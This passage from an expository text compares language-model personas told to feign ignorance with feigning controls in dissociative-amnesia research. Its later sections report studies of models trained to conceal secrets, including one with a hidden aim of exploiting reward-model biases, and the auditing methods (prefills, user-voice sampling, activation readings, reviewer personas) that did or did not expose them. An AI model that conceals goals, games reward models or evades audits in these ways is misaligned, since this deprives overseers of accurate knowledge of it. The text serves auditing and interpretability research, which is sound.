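In several of the DID experiments, actors learned some material and then had to behave as though one of their identities had never seen it. A user can give a language model a similar instruction by telling it to play someone who has never heard of a product, who died in 1934 or who cannot subtract. The model still has the knowledge in its weights or context, so researchers can check whether that knowledge affects its answers. Most who have done so wanted to know whether personas can stand in for people in surveys, classrooms and games, and were not studying memory.

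### Ratings of real and invented products

Some companies and social scientists now have language models answer questionnaires as many different personas. If a persona is supposed to know nothing about a food supplement, its rating of the supplement should not depend on the model's knowledge of it. But a rating has no correct answer, so you can't tell from a single rating whether that knowledge influenced it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared each rating with the same persona's rating of something that does not exist.

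The researchers collected obscure but real names from six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands, and recorded whether the documented facts about each were favourable or unfavourable. They then invented a twin for each name, such as "psyllyer humb" for "psyllium husk". Some twins came from a language model outside the families under test and others from a program that generates nonwords.

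A twin is only useful if the tested models have no information about it. The researchers searched for the invented names in Wikipedia and two other databases, compared their letter patterns and length with those of the real names, and asked every model in the study whether it recognised them. They discarded 697 of the 1,158 candidates because at least one model answered yes. The final set had 178 pairs, 88 with favourable facts and 90 with unfavourable ones.

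In the experiments with patients, the never-taught controls were people who had not heard the story. Lee and colleagues instead kept the respondent the same and changed the material. Suppose a persona gives psyllium husk a 5 and its twin a 4. A cautious character, a low opinion of supplements or a liking for Latin-sounding words should affect both ratings about equally, so the extra point must come from something only the real name has. If the twin is a good match, the extra point comes from the network's knowledge of the real item.

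In one experiment, the researchers described a persona with little relevant knowledge in the prompt, added that she had never heard of a particular item, and then asked whether she knew it. They put 96 such questions about 24 real items to each of two endpoints (models that customers reach through a company's interface), and the persona never claimed to know the item.

The ratings came from a separate experiment with 145,560 trials at five endpoints. In 32,760 of those trials, the prompt included the sentence telling the persona that it had never heard of the item. Personas in these trials rated favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.243 to 0.407. Of the 88 favourable items, 72 scored higher than their twins, and the average difference was between 0.188 and 0.407 at every endpoint, so the difference does not come from a few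 unusual items or one model.

In the other trials, Lee and colleagues asked the persona whether it knew the item, before or after the rating. Without the explicit sentence, low-knowledge personas claimed to know 14.3% of the favourable real items and none of the twins. In the trials where the persona said it did not know the item, the difference was 0.391 points when the question came before the rating and 0.467 when it came after.

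The low-knowledge role had a large effect. When the question about knowledge came after the rating, an expert persona that was free to use what the network knew rated the favourable items 5.51 on average. Low-knowledge personas rated the same items 3.89 and the twins 3.37. They therefore rated real items about half a point above the twins, while the expert rated them more than two points above. The comparison is rough, because an expert may also be more enthusiastic in general, but it suggests that the role removed most of the effect of knowledge, though not all.

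### Separating familiarity from content

A persona might rate a real item higher because the name is familiar to the network or because the network has learned something good about the item. Testing bad items as well as good ones helps to separate these explanations. Familiarity should raise the ratings of both, whereas learned facts should raise the ratings of good items and lower those of bad ones.

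Let d₊ be the average difference between real items and twins when the facts are favourable, and d₋ the same difference when they are unfavourable. Lee and colleagues calculate

F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

They interpret F, the part that both kinds of item share, as familiarity, and S, the part that changes direction with the facts, as content.

For household chemicals, d₊ was +0.285 and d₋ was −0.565. So

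F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425

The persona had supposedly never heard of any of these chemicals, but it rated the ones with a bad record more than half a point lower than invented ones. A preference for familiar names would instead have raised the ratings of the chemicals with a bad record.

F may be negative because bad facts affected ratings more strongly than good facts did, which is a simpler explanation than familiarity making chemicals less appealing. The calculation assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. If familiarity had no effect, and bad facts lowered ratings by 0.565 while good facts raised them by 0.285, F would still be −0.140.

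The other areas gave different results:

| Area | Favourable items (d₊) | Unfavourable items (d₋) | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

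Personas rated companies with a bad record well above invented companies. Lee and colleagues think this depends on the question. For chemicals, they asked how safe the chemical was to use at home, which is directly about the hazard. For brands, they asked how likely the persona was to buy from the company, and even a company with a poor reputation may seem a safer choice than a meaningless name. Across all six areas, the opposite effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an average of +0.077 for unfavourable items. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the network's knowledge of bad facts had no influence.

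The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers grouped the areas by type of question after seeing the overall average, and the areas differ in their items as well as their questions. Each area also had only 10 to 16 pairs of each kind.

### What the twins cannot rule out

Lee and colleagues did not test people who had never heard of the items. Such people might also rate the real product higher, because its name can be informative. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is and may guess that the product comes from a plant, but could infer nothing from "humb". Some of the 0.324 points may therefore come from sensible guessing, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot separate from knowledge of the item.

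One of their own results shows that names carry such hints. With no persona in the prompt, models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than those of unfavourable items. The matching was also imperfect, since token count in the larger pool of names distinguished real names from invented ones somewhat better than the researchers had wanted.

The screening removed every name that a model reported recognising, but it could not remove names that a model recognised but denied recognising. The study's main finding is that such denials are unreliable. If some of the invented twins were familiar to the models, however, the difference between real and invented items would probably have been smaller, so this weakness is unlikely to have created the result.

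All five endpoints belong to two model families from two commercial providers, so other models may behave differently. The best-supported conclusion is that telling these personas they had never heard of an item did not make them treat it like an invented item.

### Characters confined to a date

When a model is told to ignore events after a certain date, researchers can test it with questions that have correct answers. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. Others happened too late for any of the models to know about them. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well.

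The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on events they could have read about. The other 52% remained, which suggests that the models were still using their knowledge of the outcomes.

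Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the later questions were not simply harder. Comparing two models gives stronger evidence. On questions about the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general. This is close to comparing a feigning control with a never-taught control, although the two models differ in more than their training data.

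The models' written reasoning rarely showed that they were using later information. About 98% of the explanations that Li, Wang and colleagues checked mentioned nothing from after the permitted date. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Models trained specifically for reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though their explanations appeared to mention later events slightly less often.

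Reasoning seemed to help in an earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also gave models an earlier cutoff date. When a question was directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time, but they did so only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For instance, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. On these indirect questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with less than 16% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3.

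The two results may be compatible. The Olympics question has an obvious answer for someone who does not know about the pandemic, and a model that reasons carefully can work out that answer and choose it, as someone skilled at feigning ignorance would. Estimating the probability of an uncertain event has no such obvious answer. The outcome can then affect the model's estimate even if the model leaves it out of its reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

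Models playing characters from history or fiction often deny knowing about something and then answer questions about it. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 characters on modern inventions and on people or things from outside their own worlds. In an invented example, a model playing Jane Austen might be asked whether she knows what a smartphone is. In a separate conversation, it would get a factual question about smartphones with five possible answers, including "I cannot answer that question". Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly denied knowledge 94.0% of the time but declined to answer the factual question only 64.4% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 91.3% and 18.9%.

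To check whether models were just guessing, Han and colleagues took cases in which a character had denied knowing some person or thing and the model had then picked the right fact about it. They gave the same model a role that should know about that person or thing and asked for facts about it again. Five of the six models were right in at least 78% of these cases, so they probably had the knowledge. The patients in the 2006 multiple-choice experiment, by contrast, chose right answers less often than people who were guessing.

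A model sometimes denies knowing something and gives the answer in the same reply. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 dead historical figures and asked them about American presidents. When asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie said she did not know, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden. The small Llama model in the study declined 18.7% of the questions about events after the character's death, yet it answered 93.8% of all such questions.

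This is weaker evidence of failed suppression than the forecasting study provides, because the prompt did not include an instruction that characters should know nothing about events after their death, and it instructed the model to output only the answer. Bai and colleagues accept that a user might reasonably want Marie Curie to answer anyway.

Researchers noticed the problem in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found in *TimeChara* that characters revealed knowledge from after their point in time, and Sadeq and colleagues found that the model's knowledge made fictional characters go beyond their proper scope.

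### Students who should make mistakes

Teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and test designers can use them to estimate how hard a question is. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated pupil's mistakes should follow from the particular gap or misunderstanding it is meant to have, and that it should otherwise perform at the expected level instead of making random errors.

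Telling a model to play someone who knows less often hardly lowers its score. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told more than 20 models to answer exam questions as weak students, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The prompts contained little detail about what a weak student is like and no examples of real students' errors, so more detailed instructions might have worked better.

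Other studies did find lower scores. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) gave seven models a broad knowledge test in many roles, and their average score rose with the persona's education level. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) asked 11 models to answer as average American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. The instructions changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched real pupils in both mathematics and reading in all three grades.

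A lower score also does not prove that the model has held back the right knowledge, because the prompt may have disrupted the model. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in *Principled Personas* and found that the persona's level of education often had an inconsistent or negligible effect. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower scores by almost 30 percentage points.

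Stereotypes can have a similar effect. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a 2024 study in which Gupta and colleagues found that models reasoned less well when playing members of certain demographic groups. One model refused to do a calculation because it was playing a physically disabled person. Nobody had told these personas that they lacked the ability, so the lower scores are not evidence that the models can suppress knowledge on request.

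A stricter test is whether a simulated pupil keeps a misunderstanding until somebody corrects it. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, and gets 63 instead of 57. An explanation of borrowing should help, but a remark about some other mistake should not. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, measured this with a selective flip score:

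SFS = T − (M + G) / 2

The score is T − (M + G) / 2, where T is how often the pupil switches to the right answer after feedback on its real misunderstanding, M is how often it switches after feedback on a different one, and G is how often it switches when the teacher only says that the answer is wrong. A perfectly selective pupil would score 1. With one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, respectively, so its score was 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) / 2, or 0.10. Almost any correction led it to solve the problem properly.

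There are two reasons not to judge the models too harshly. The prompt gave them the pupil's wrong answer but not the misunderstanding behind it. The researchers also did not test real pupils, some of whom would find their mistake too after being told they were wrong. Extra training raised the score by as much as 0.56, so models can learn to be more selective.

Including earlier conversation in the prompt makes the role harder to maintain. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, collected teachers' remarks that had led a simulated pupil to show too much ability, and gave them to several models again. In a subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3 showed too much ability 61.7% of the time when it saw only the teacher's remark, and 90.0% when the prompt also contained the earlier conversation. Because the researchers selected remarks that had already caused this failure,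 these are not general failure rates.

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better at holding back what they knew. However, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which the most capable models were the worst at this. The type of instruction may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave the models detailed pupil profiles, which more capable models may follow more closely. A model told only to be a weak student has no indication of which questions to get wrong.

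### Secrets between characters in one scene

In most of the experiments described so far, the knowledge a persona is supposed to lack is in the model's weights. It can also be in the context, as when one character in a story hears something that another does not. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 short scenes of this kind. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks a character who speaks no Spanish what the mechanics said, and the model has to write that character's reply.

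Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as a glove in a sewer. Zhang counted how often replies used the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they used the twin's fact. Lucky guesses should be equally common for both facts, so they cancel out.

Eleven models with published weights used the hidden fact more often than this baseline, by 67 percentage points when the character could not understand the speech and by 72 points when the character could not hear it. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the language, ten of the eleven correctly answered no in at least 87% of scenes. Even in the scenes they had judged correctly, the models used the hidden fact 68 points more often than the baseline.

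The secrets also influenced what characters did. In a test with four of the models, a character had to choose between two places to search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other changed how often the character chose each place by 49 to 63 percentage points.

Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol used the secret at most one percentage point more often than the baseline in the main conditions, although it repeated what the character was allowed to know in nearly every reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the secret 26 points more often than the baseline when the prompt listed only the languages the character spoke, and 3 points more often when Zhang let the model reason for longer. A model can therefore suppress what it knows almost completely, at least in what a character says.

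However, Zhang asked the proprietary models only what the other characters had said, not where to search. In Lee's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored perfectly when asked whether it knew an item, but its ratings still differed between real items and twins. An indirect test of GPT-6 Sol might show a similar effect or none.

Whether a model avoided using speech its persona had not heard could also depend on small details of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B did not use unheard speech with one layout of the scene's data, but its use was 62 points above the baseline with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's use rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed several features of the prompt together.

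Zhang suggests that models follow a habit learned from fiction, in which the author knows everything and the reader is often told things that a character doesn't know. Results from open-weight models support this, since they revealed the secret almost as often in the role of the scene's author (76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech) as in the role of the character (82 and 87). The network needs information about David's plan to write Linda's lines, and in these scenes it often failed to keep that information out of them.

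The most reliable remedy was to remove the secret from the context and leave only what the character could observe, which reduced average use of the hidden facts to zero. The model then lacks the fact instead of being instructed to act ignorant of it. This works only when the fact is nowhere else, because editing a prompt cannot remove what the model learned in training, such as facts about psyllium husk.

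### Instructed personas as feigning controls

A persona told to know nothing is in much the same position as the actors in the DID experiments. Both have access to the information but are instructed to behave as though one character does not. The personas in Lee's study never claimed to know an item, and the actors in Marsh's study reported recognising almost none of the other identity's story. Both feigned ignorance less well on measures that are harder to control. The personas' ratings still favoured real items, and the actors in the concealed information test slowed down at familiar details.

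No researcher told the patients to deny anything, and as a group they recognised far more of the other identity's story than the actors did. Of the four possible reasons for saying "I don't know", withholding best fits a persona told to say it does not know something, though withholding need not involve any intention to deceive. The experiments were meant to establish which reason applies to patients.

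The persona experiments therefore provide little evidence about why patients report amnesia. They do show that denying knowledge while being indirectly affected by it is not enough to identify amnesia, because a simple instruction can produce both the denial and the effect. The combination is not a sign of feigning either, since implicit memory would also produce it.

The comparison to actors is also limited, because an actor can plan convincing mistakes and usually explain the plan afterwards, while a model's account of its own answers may not be accurate. A persona that denies knowing something without being prompted to would be a closer parallel to the patients, and researchers have produced such personas through training.

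## Models trained to use a fact and deny it

Training can teach an assistant persona to deny knowing something even when nothing in the prompt tells it to. Researchers make such models to practise auditing, the search for goals or knowledge that a model does not disclose. Auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether they missed something. When researchers plant the secret themselves, they can measure how well each method uncovers it.

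### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. The word model has a secret word, which is "gold", "moon" or "flag" depending on the copy, and plays a guessing game in which it gives hints but never says the word. The instruction model receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish or in the style of a telegram, but will not decode it for the user. The gender model gives advice suited to a woman or to a man, depending on the copy, but if the user asks, it says it cannot tell their gender.

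The word and the user's gender are in the models' weights, while the hidden instruction is in the context. According to the researchers, the training examples never stated the word or the gender outright, so the models had to infer them. The gender model learned from 500 questions about topics such as diet and clothes, all answered for a user of the same gender. Another 150 examples taught it to decline when users asked what their gender was.

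The models deny knowledge in different senses. The word model usually replies that it may not reveal the word, which implies that there is one. The gender model replies that it does not have the information, so it more closely resembles a patient who reports amnesia.

To verify that the models used their secrets, the researchers compared each one with a copy of the same network that had never been taught the secret. They asked the word models to think of any word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. They gave the instruction models 20 hidden instructions that had not appeared in training. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose right answers depended on gender, including one about the user's sex chromosomes.

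The untrained copies scored at or near chance. The trained models did far better, about as well as untrained copies that were given the secret in the prompt. A gender model can therefore say it doesn't know whether the user is a woman and still choose the right answers when it only has to give a letter.

### How often auditors found the secret

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and saw one exchange at a time. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Because the same instruction can be worded in several ways, GPT-4 rated each of the five guesses for similarity to the real instruction, and the highest rating counted.

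A direct question and the model's reply gave the auditor almost no information. Cywiński and colleagues then gave it more help. Some methods changed the conversation, for instance by starting the model's reply with an agreement to answer and letting the model continue from there. Others added random noise to the model's activations or read information from them. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender, and the similarity score out of 100 for the instruction.

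| What the auditor saw besides the direct question and reply | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Reply after many examples of assistants revealing secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Reply produced with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Likely next words, read from a middle layer | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words that the activations most resemble | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
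| Descriptions of active internal features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Reply continued from supplied opening words | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Message written by the model as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Random guessing would get the gender right half the time, so a score of 50.5 means the denial revealed nothing about it. The last two methods almost always uncovered the gender and the instruction, but no method did well on the word.

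The network still had the word, although it was hard to find. When the researchers supplied the opening of a reply, the model often completed it with a wrong word, such as "secret". It was much more likely to give the right word when they also asked for it in another language. They think training suppressed the English word itself but left its translations available. If so, this barrier depends more on the particular word than on which persona is speaking.

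### What the activations contained

The researchers also took readings while users made ordinary requests, such as for a hint or for advice about posture. This made the readings far more useful for finding the secret word. The auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone, and 84.0% of the time when it also had the likely next words from a middle layer. For gender, descriptions of internal features raised the auditor's score from 51.8% to 85.4%, about the same as with direct questions.

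Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from untrained copies of the networks. With those, the auditor found the word only 19.4% of the time, less than with the hints alone, and the gender 50.0% of the time. The useful information therefore came from what the models had learned in training. The control is less conclusive for the hidden instruction, because the untrained network could already decode some Base64. Its readings raised the score slightly, from 23.7 to 27.4, while readings from the trained model raised it to 48.8.

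In an earlier version of the experiment, the readings looked too good because the word and gender models had trained only on their secrets, which biased their activations towards those subjects. The researchers retrained these models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

A reading can also mislead. In the copies trained to treat the user as a man, one method often ranked words related to women above words related to men. Activations of this kind show that gender is represented, but not reliably which gender the model has learned. (Probes on models with a truthful and an untruthful persona need similar care.)

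When users asked for the word directly, the best reading helped the auditor find it only 4.1% of the time. The researchers explain that a model can refuse such a request without drawing on the secret. The readings came from one layer and a few positions in the text, so the word might still have been active elsewhere. But if the researchers are right, the refusal resembles a possibility that Marsh and colleagues considered for patients, in which someone convinced that she has no memory never searches for it. A model could then store a fact and deny it without retrieving it, and "withholding" would not be quite the right word for what it does when it denies the fact.

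### When the model writes the user's lines

A network can write the user's turns in a conversation, not just the assistant's, as Claude did in the coin-flip experiment. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues introduced this as an auditing technique in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They suspected that training a model to keep a secret would mostly affect the assistant persona and might not affect what the network wrote as someone else.

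In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called a reward model scores replies in place of human judges. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting the biases of reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered the aim.

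In this first test, only 1.2% of the messages the network wrote in the user's voice contained information about the biases (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). When the network instead continued a third-person description of the assistant, the figure was 11.4%.

The gender experiment gave a far stronger result, the closest thing in these studies to transfer between identities. The network learned the fact through the assistant's answers, and the fact then appeared in lines written for a different character. A general habit of writing female users cannot explain the 97.7%, because it would have been right for the copies trained on women and wrong for those trained on men, averaging about 50%.

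The roles are reversed from the usual experiment on patients, though. The persona trained on the material denies it, and the other persona, the user, states it. The user's answer is unsurprising for that character, since people know their own gender and the user has no secret to keep. It is notable, however, that the network produces the correct answer.

It is also uncertain how much the change of persona contributed. The researchers supplied the start of the user's message so that the natural next word was the secret, and they picked the best of 100 combinations of wording in separate tests. When they supplied the start of the assistant's reply instead, the assistant revealed the gender 95.5% of the time, nearly as often as the user did. Much of the concealment may therefore depend on the assistant beginning its answer with its usual refusal.

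For the hidden instruction, the user's voice says even less about memory, because the coded text was still in the context.

In other models, text written in the user's voice revealed almost nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues recreated the model with the hidden aim using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. It learned to exploit even five biases that had appeared only in the invented documents. Before it was trained not to confess, it described the biases when questioned and also revealed them in the user's voice and in third-person descriptions. After that training, all these methods of exposing the biases failed almost completely. The training examples had taught the assistant not to confess, and the effect extended to the other voices.

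Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the technique on a wider range of models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden habits and not to confess it. A language model acting as an auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it used ordinary conversation. The success rate was still about 35% with simple sampling methods, which included having the audited model write as the user. It rose to 53.2% when a helper model wrote varied conversations for the audited model to continue as the user.

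One of the hidden habits was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed it. But when the helper had two of these models write users' messages, those users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the habit in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other. The messages showed only what kind of user had appeared in the training material, so the agent had to infer the habit itself.

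These experiments suggest that a fact learned through one persona's lines can appear in another's, and can do so almost every time when the next words require it. But concealment can also spread between personas, so a user's message that doesn't reveal the fact is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### A second persona that reviews the first

Researchers can also train a new persona to report what the assistant conceals, instead of borrowing the user's voice. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts this persona in a small set of extra weights that the researchers can switch on and off. The assistant answers with the extra weights off, so the second persona cannot influence its answer. The researchers then switch them on, and the second persona reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail.

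To train the reviewer, they gave models the same task under two sets of instructions. In one example, a model commented on an essay, once with no special guidance and once with an instruction to avoid upsetting the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the instructions behind each answer and wrote a first-person review of it. The reviews therefore drew on information missing from the answer itself, which was meant to encourage the reviewer to do more than judge the answer's text alone.

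The main test used the rebuilt Llama model with its invented biases. Half of the answers under review contained one of the biases. Without the add-on, the model flagged 0% of the biased answers. The second persona flagged 96.6% of them and passed 95.3% of the clean ones.

An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned about the biases, flagged 46.1% of the same biased answers. This never-taught baseline serves the same purpose as the score of people in Marsh's experiment who had not heard the story. Many of the biases can be noticed without being taught, because chocolate in a salad dressing recipe looks wrong even if you don't know why it is there. Only a detection rate above this baseline can be evidence that the second persona draws on what the first has learned.

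But the rise from 46.1% to 96.6% may overstate that knowledge, because the ordinary model lacked practice at reviewing as well as information about the biases. An ordinary model given the same reviewer training would have been a better control, but the experiment did not include one.

The written reviews are better evidence of shared knowledge than the difference in scores, although the examples are selected. Many named the particular bias behind an answer, and some cited an invented Oxford study from the training documents. One review, written in an empty conversation with no answer to inspect, said that the model tended to ask for tips in German and to pay too many compliments in Chinese. A reviewer who had never seen the documents could not have guessed such details.

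### What the masked versions add

In the highest-scoring version, the add-on is active while the network rereads the whole conversation, so the resulting activations differ slightly from those the assistant had when it wrote the answer. Dietz and colleagues also trained masked versions, in which the add-on has no effect until the answer is finished. The second persona then works from the assistant's original activations, so these versions are a stricter test of what one persona can recover from another.

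The training answers came either from ordinary Llama or from the concealing model itself. In the second case, the researchers left out all topics related to reward. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the published rates by counting flagged biased answers as hits and flagged clean answers as false alarms.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
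| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% | 2.02 |
| Unmasked, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.50 |
| Unmasked, trained on the concealing model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 3.49 |
| Masked, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 2.14 |
| Masked, trained on the concealing model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 2.60 |

The first masked version flagged far more biased answers than ordinary Llama did, but it also flagged five times as many clean ones, and its d′ was hardly any higher. The increase may mainly reflect a lower threshold for flagging any answer. The masked version trained on the concealing model's own answers was better at telling biased answers from clean ones, though it wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the clean ones.

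Dietz and colleagues point out that masking also prevents the add-on from learning to bring out relevant parts of the earlier text, so the masked results do not show that the assistant's activations lacked the information. Still, the strongest results come from the versions that reprocess the conversation, not from those that read the assistant's states unchanged.

Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance variation in training. They also tried two to four wordings of the request for a review and reported the best result for each version. For some versions, the wording changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

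In a separate experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much a reviewer relies on inside knowledge. They trained one copy of a smaller network, Gemma 3 12B, to review its own answers and another to review answers by Qwen3 14B, where Gemma can't have inside knowledge of why the answer was written. They then paired biased answers with neutral instructions and neutral answers with biased ones, to see how much this would mislead the reviewers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 for Qwen's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning and the rest to surface cues. They describe the estimate as approximate, and it assumes that surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers.

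The second persona was bad at spotting invented statistics unless it had been trained on that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the network may produce a false figure without representing it as false. The second persona would then have no such information to report.

### Self-reports can be wrong

Another removable add-on revealed less in the same rebuilt model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took several hundred copies of a network, each with known habits, and trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own habits. They then attached it to the model with the reward biases and asked 100 general questions. The model named 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it. It had picked up one of the 16 without being directly trained to exploit it. But even with the add-on, the model never said that it was trying to please a reward model,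 which was the aim behind all the biases.

A detailed confession can be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same method on seven planted behaviours. It identified some, but when it missed one, it consistently described behaviours the model did not have. Their add-on detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. Researchers therefore have to check a second persona's report against the facts, just as they would the first persona's denial.

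### Concealment that nobody built for an experiment

Researchers trained all of these models to conceal by giving them examples of concealment. The models show that one network can use a fact and deny it, but not how often ordinary training produces that combination. The concealed facts may also be unusually easy to find inside these networks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a network's representations, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be more spread out.

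Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that developers in China had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models made for research. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, which suggests that they had the information.

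After the researchers trained the smaller model to be honest about unrelated subjects, it correctly gave 73% of the facts over ten attempts, up from 26%. The training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

Prompting the models to write in the user's voice worked less well here than simply asking the question. One model tended to stop early, and the other finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply. When the researchers instead dropped the chat format and had the network continue a document in which an unbiased AI answered the question, it gave many more true facts. Changing persona can therefore reveal withheld knowledge outside purpose-built models too, but the result depends on the persona.

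The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's own answer as another model's work, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. When they asked the smaller model about errors in its own last answer, it reported more errors after true answers than after false ones. Its ability to report errors depended on whose answer it was supposed to be judging. This parallels the question of ownership in patients more closely than most persona experiments do.

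Even this result does not show how often personas in ordinary models deny what the network uses. The developers had deliberately trained the models to censor, and the researchers narrowed an original 960 questions to those that one of the models answered especially badly. To estimate that rate, they would need a broad sample of denials and an independent way to establish what the network knew in each case.

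That second requirement is hard to meet in a model without a planted secret. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, one of its commercial models, comment on its own role-play in a voice other than the assistant's. In some comments, the model considered whether the role-play was deceptive. Anthropic thought the model might just have been checking whether to refuse, but could not rule out that it regarded the role-play as deceptive, and had no known answer to check this against.

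## What a model's activations show when a persona is wrong or ignores a rule

A persona can answer a question wrongly even when the network that produces it has the right answer. To find out when this happens, researchers ask the persona questions whose answers they know and, when it answers wrongly, check whether the network's activations contain the correct answer. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations.

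### Training and testing a probe

For each token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

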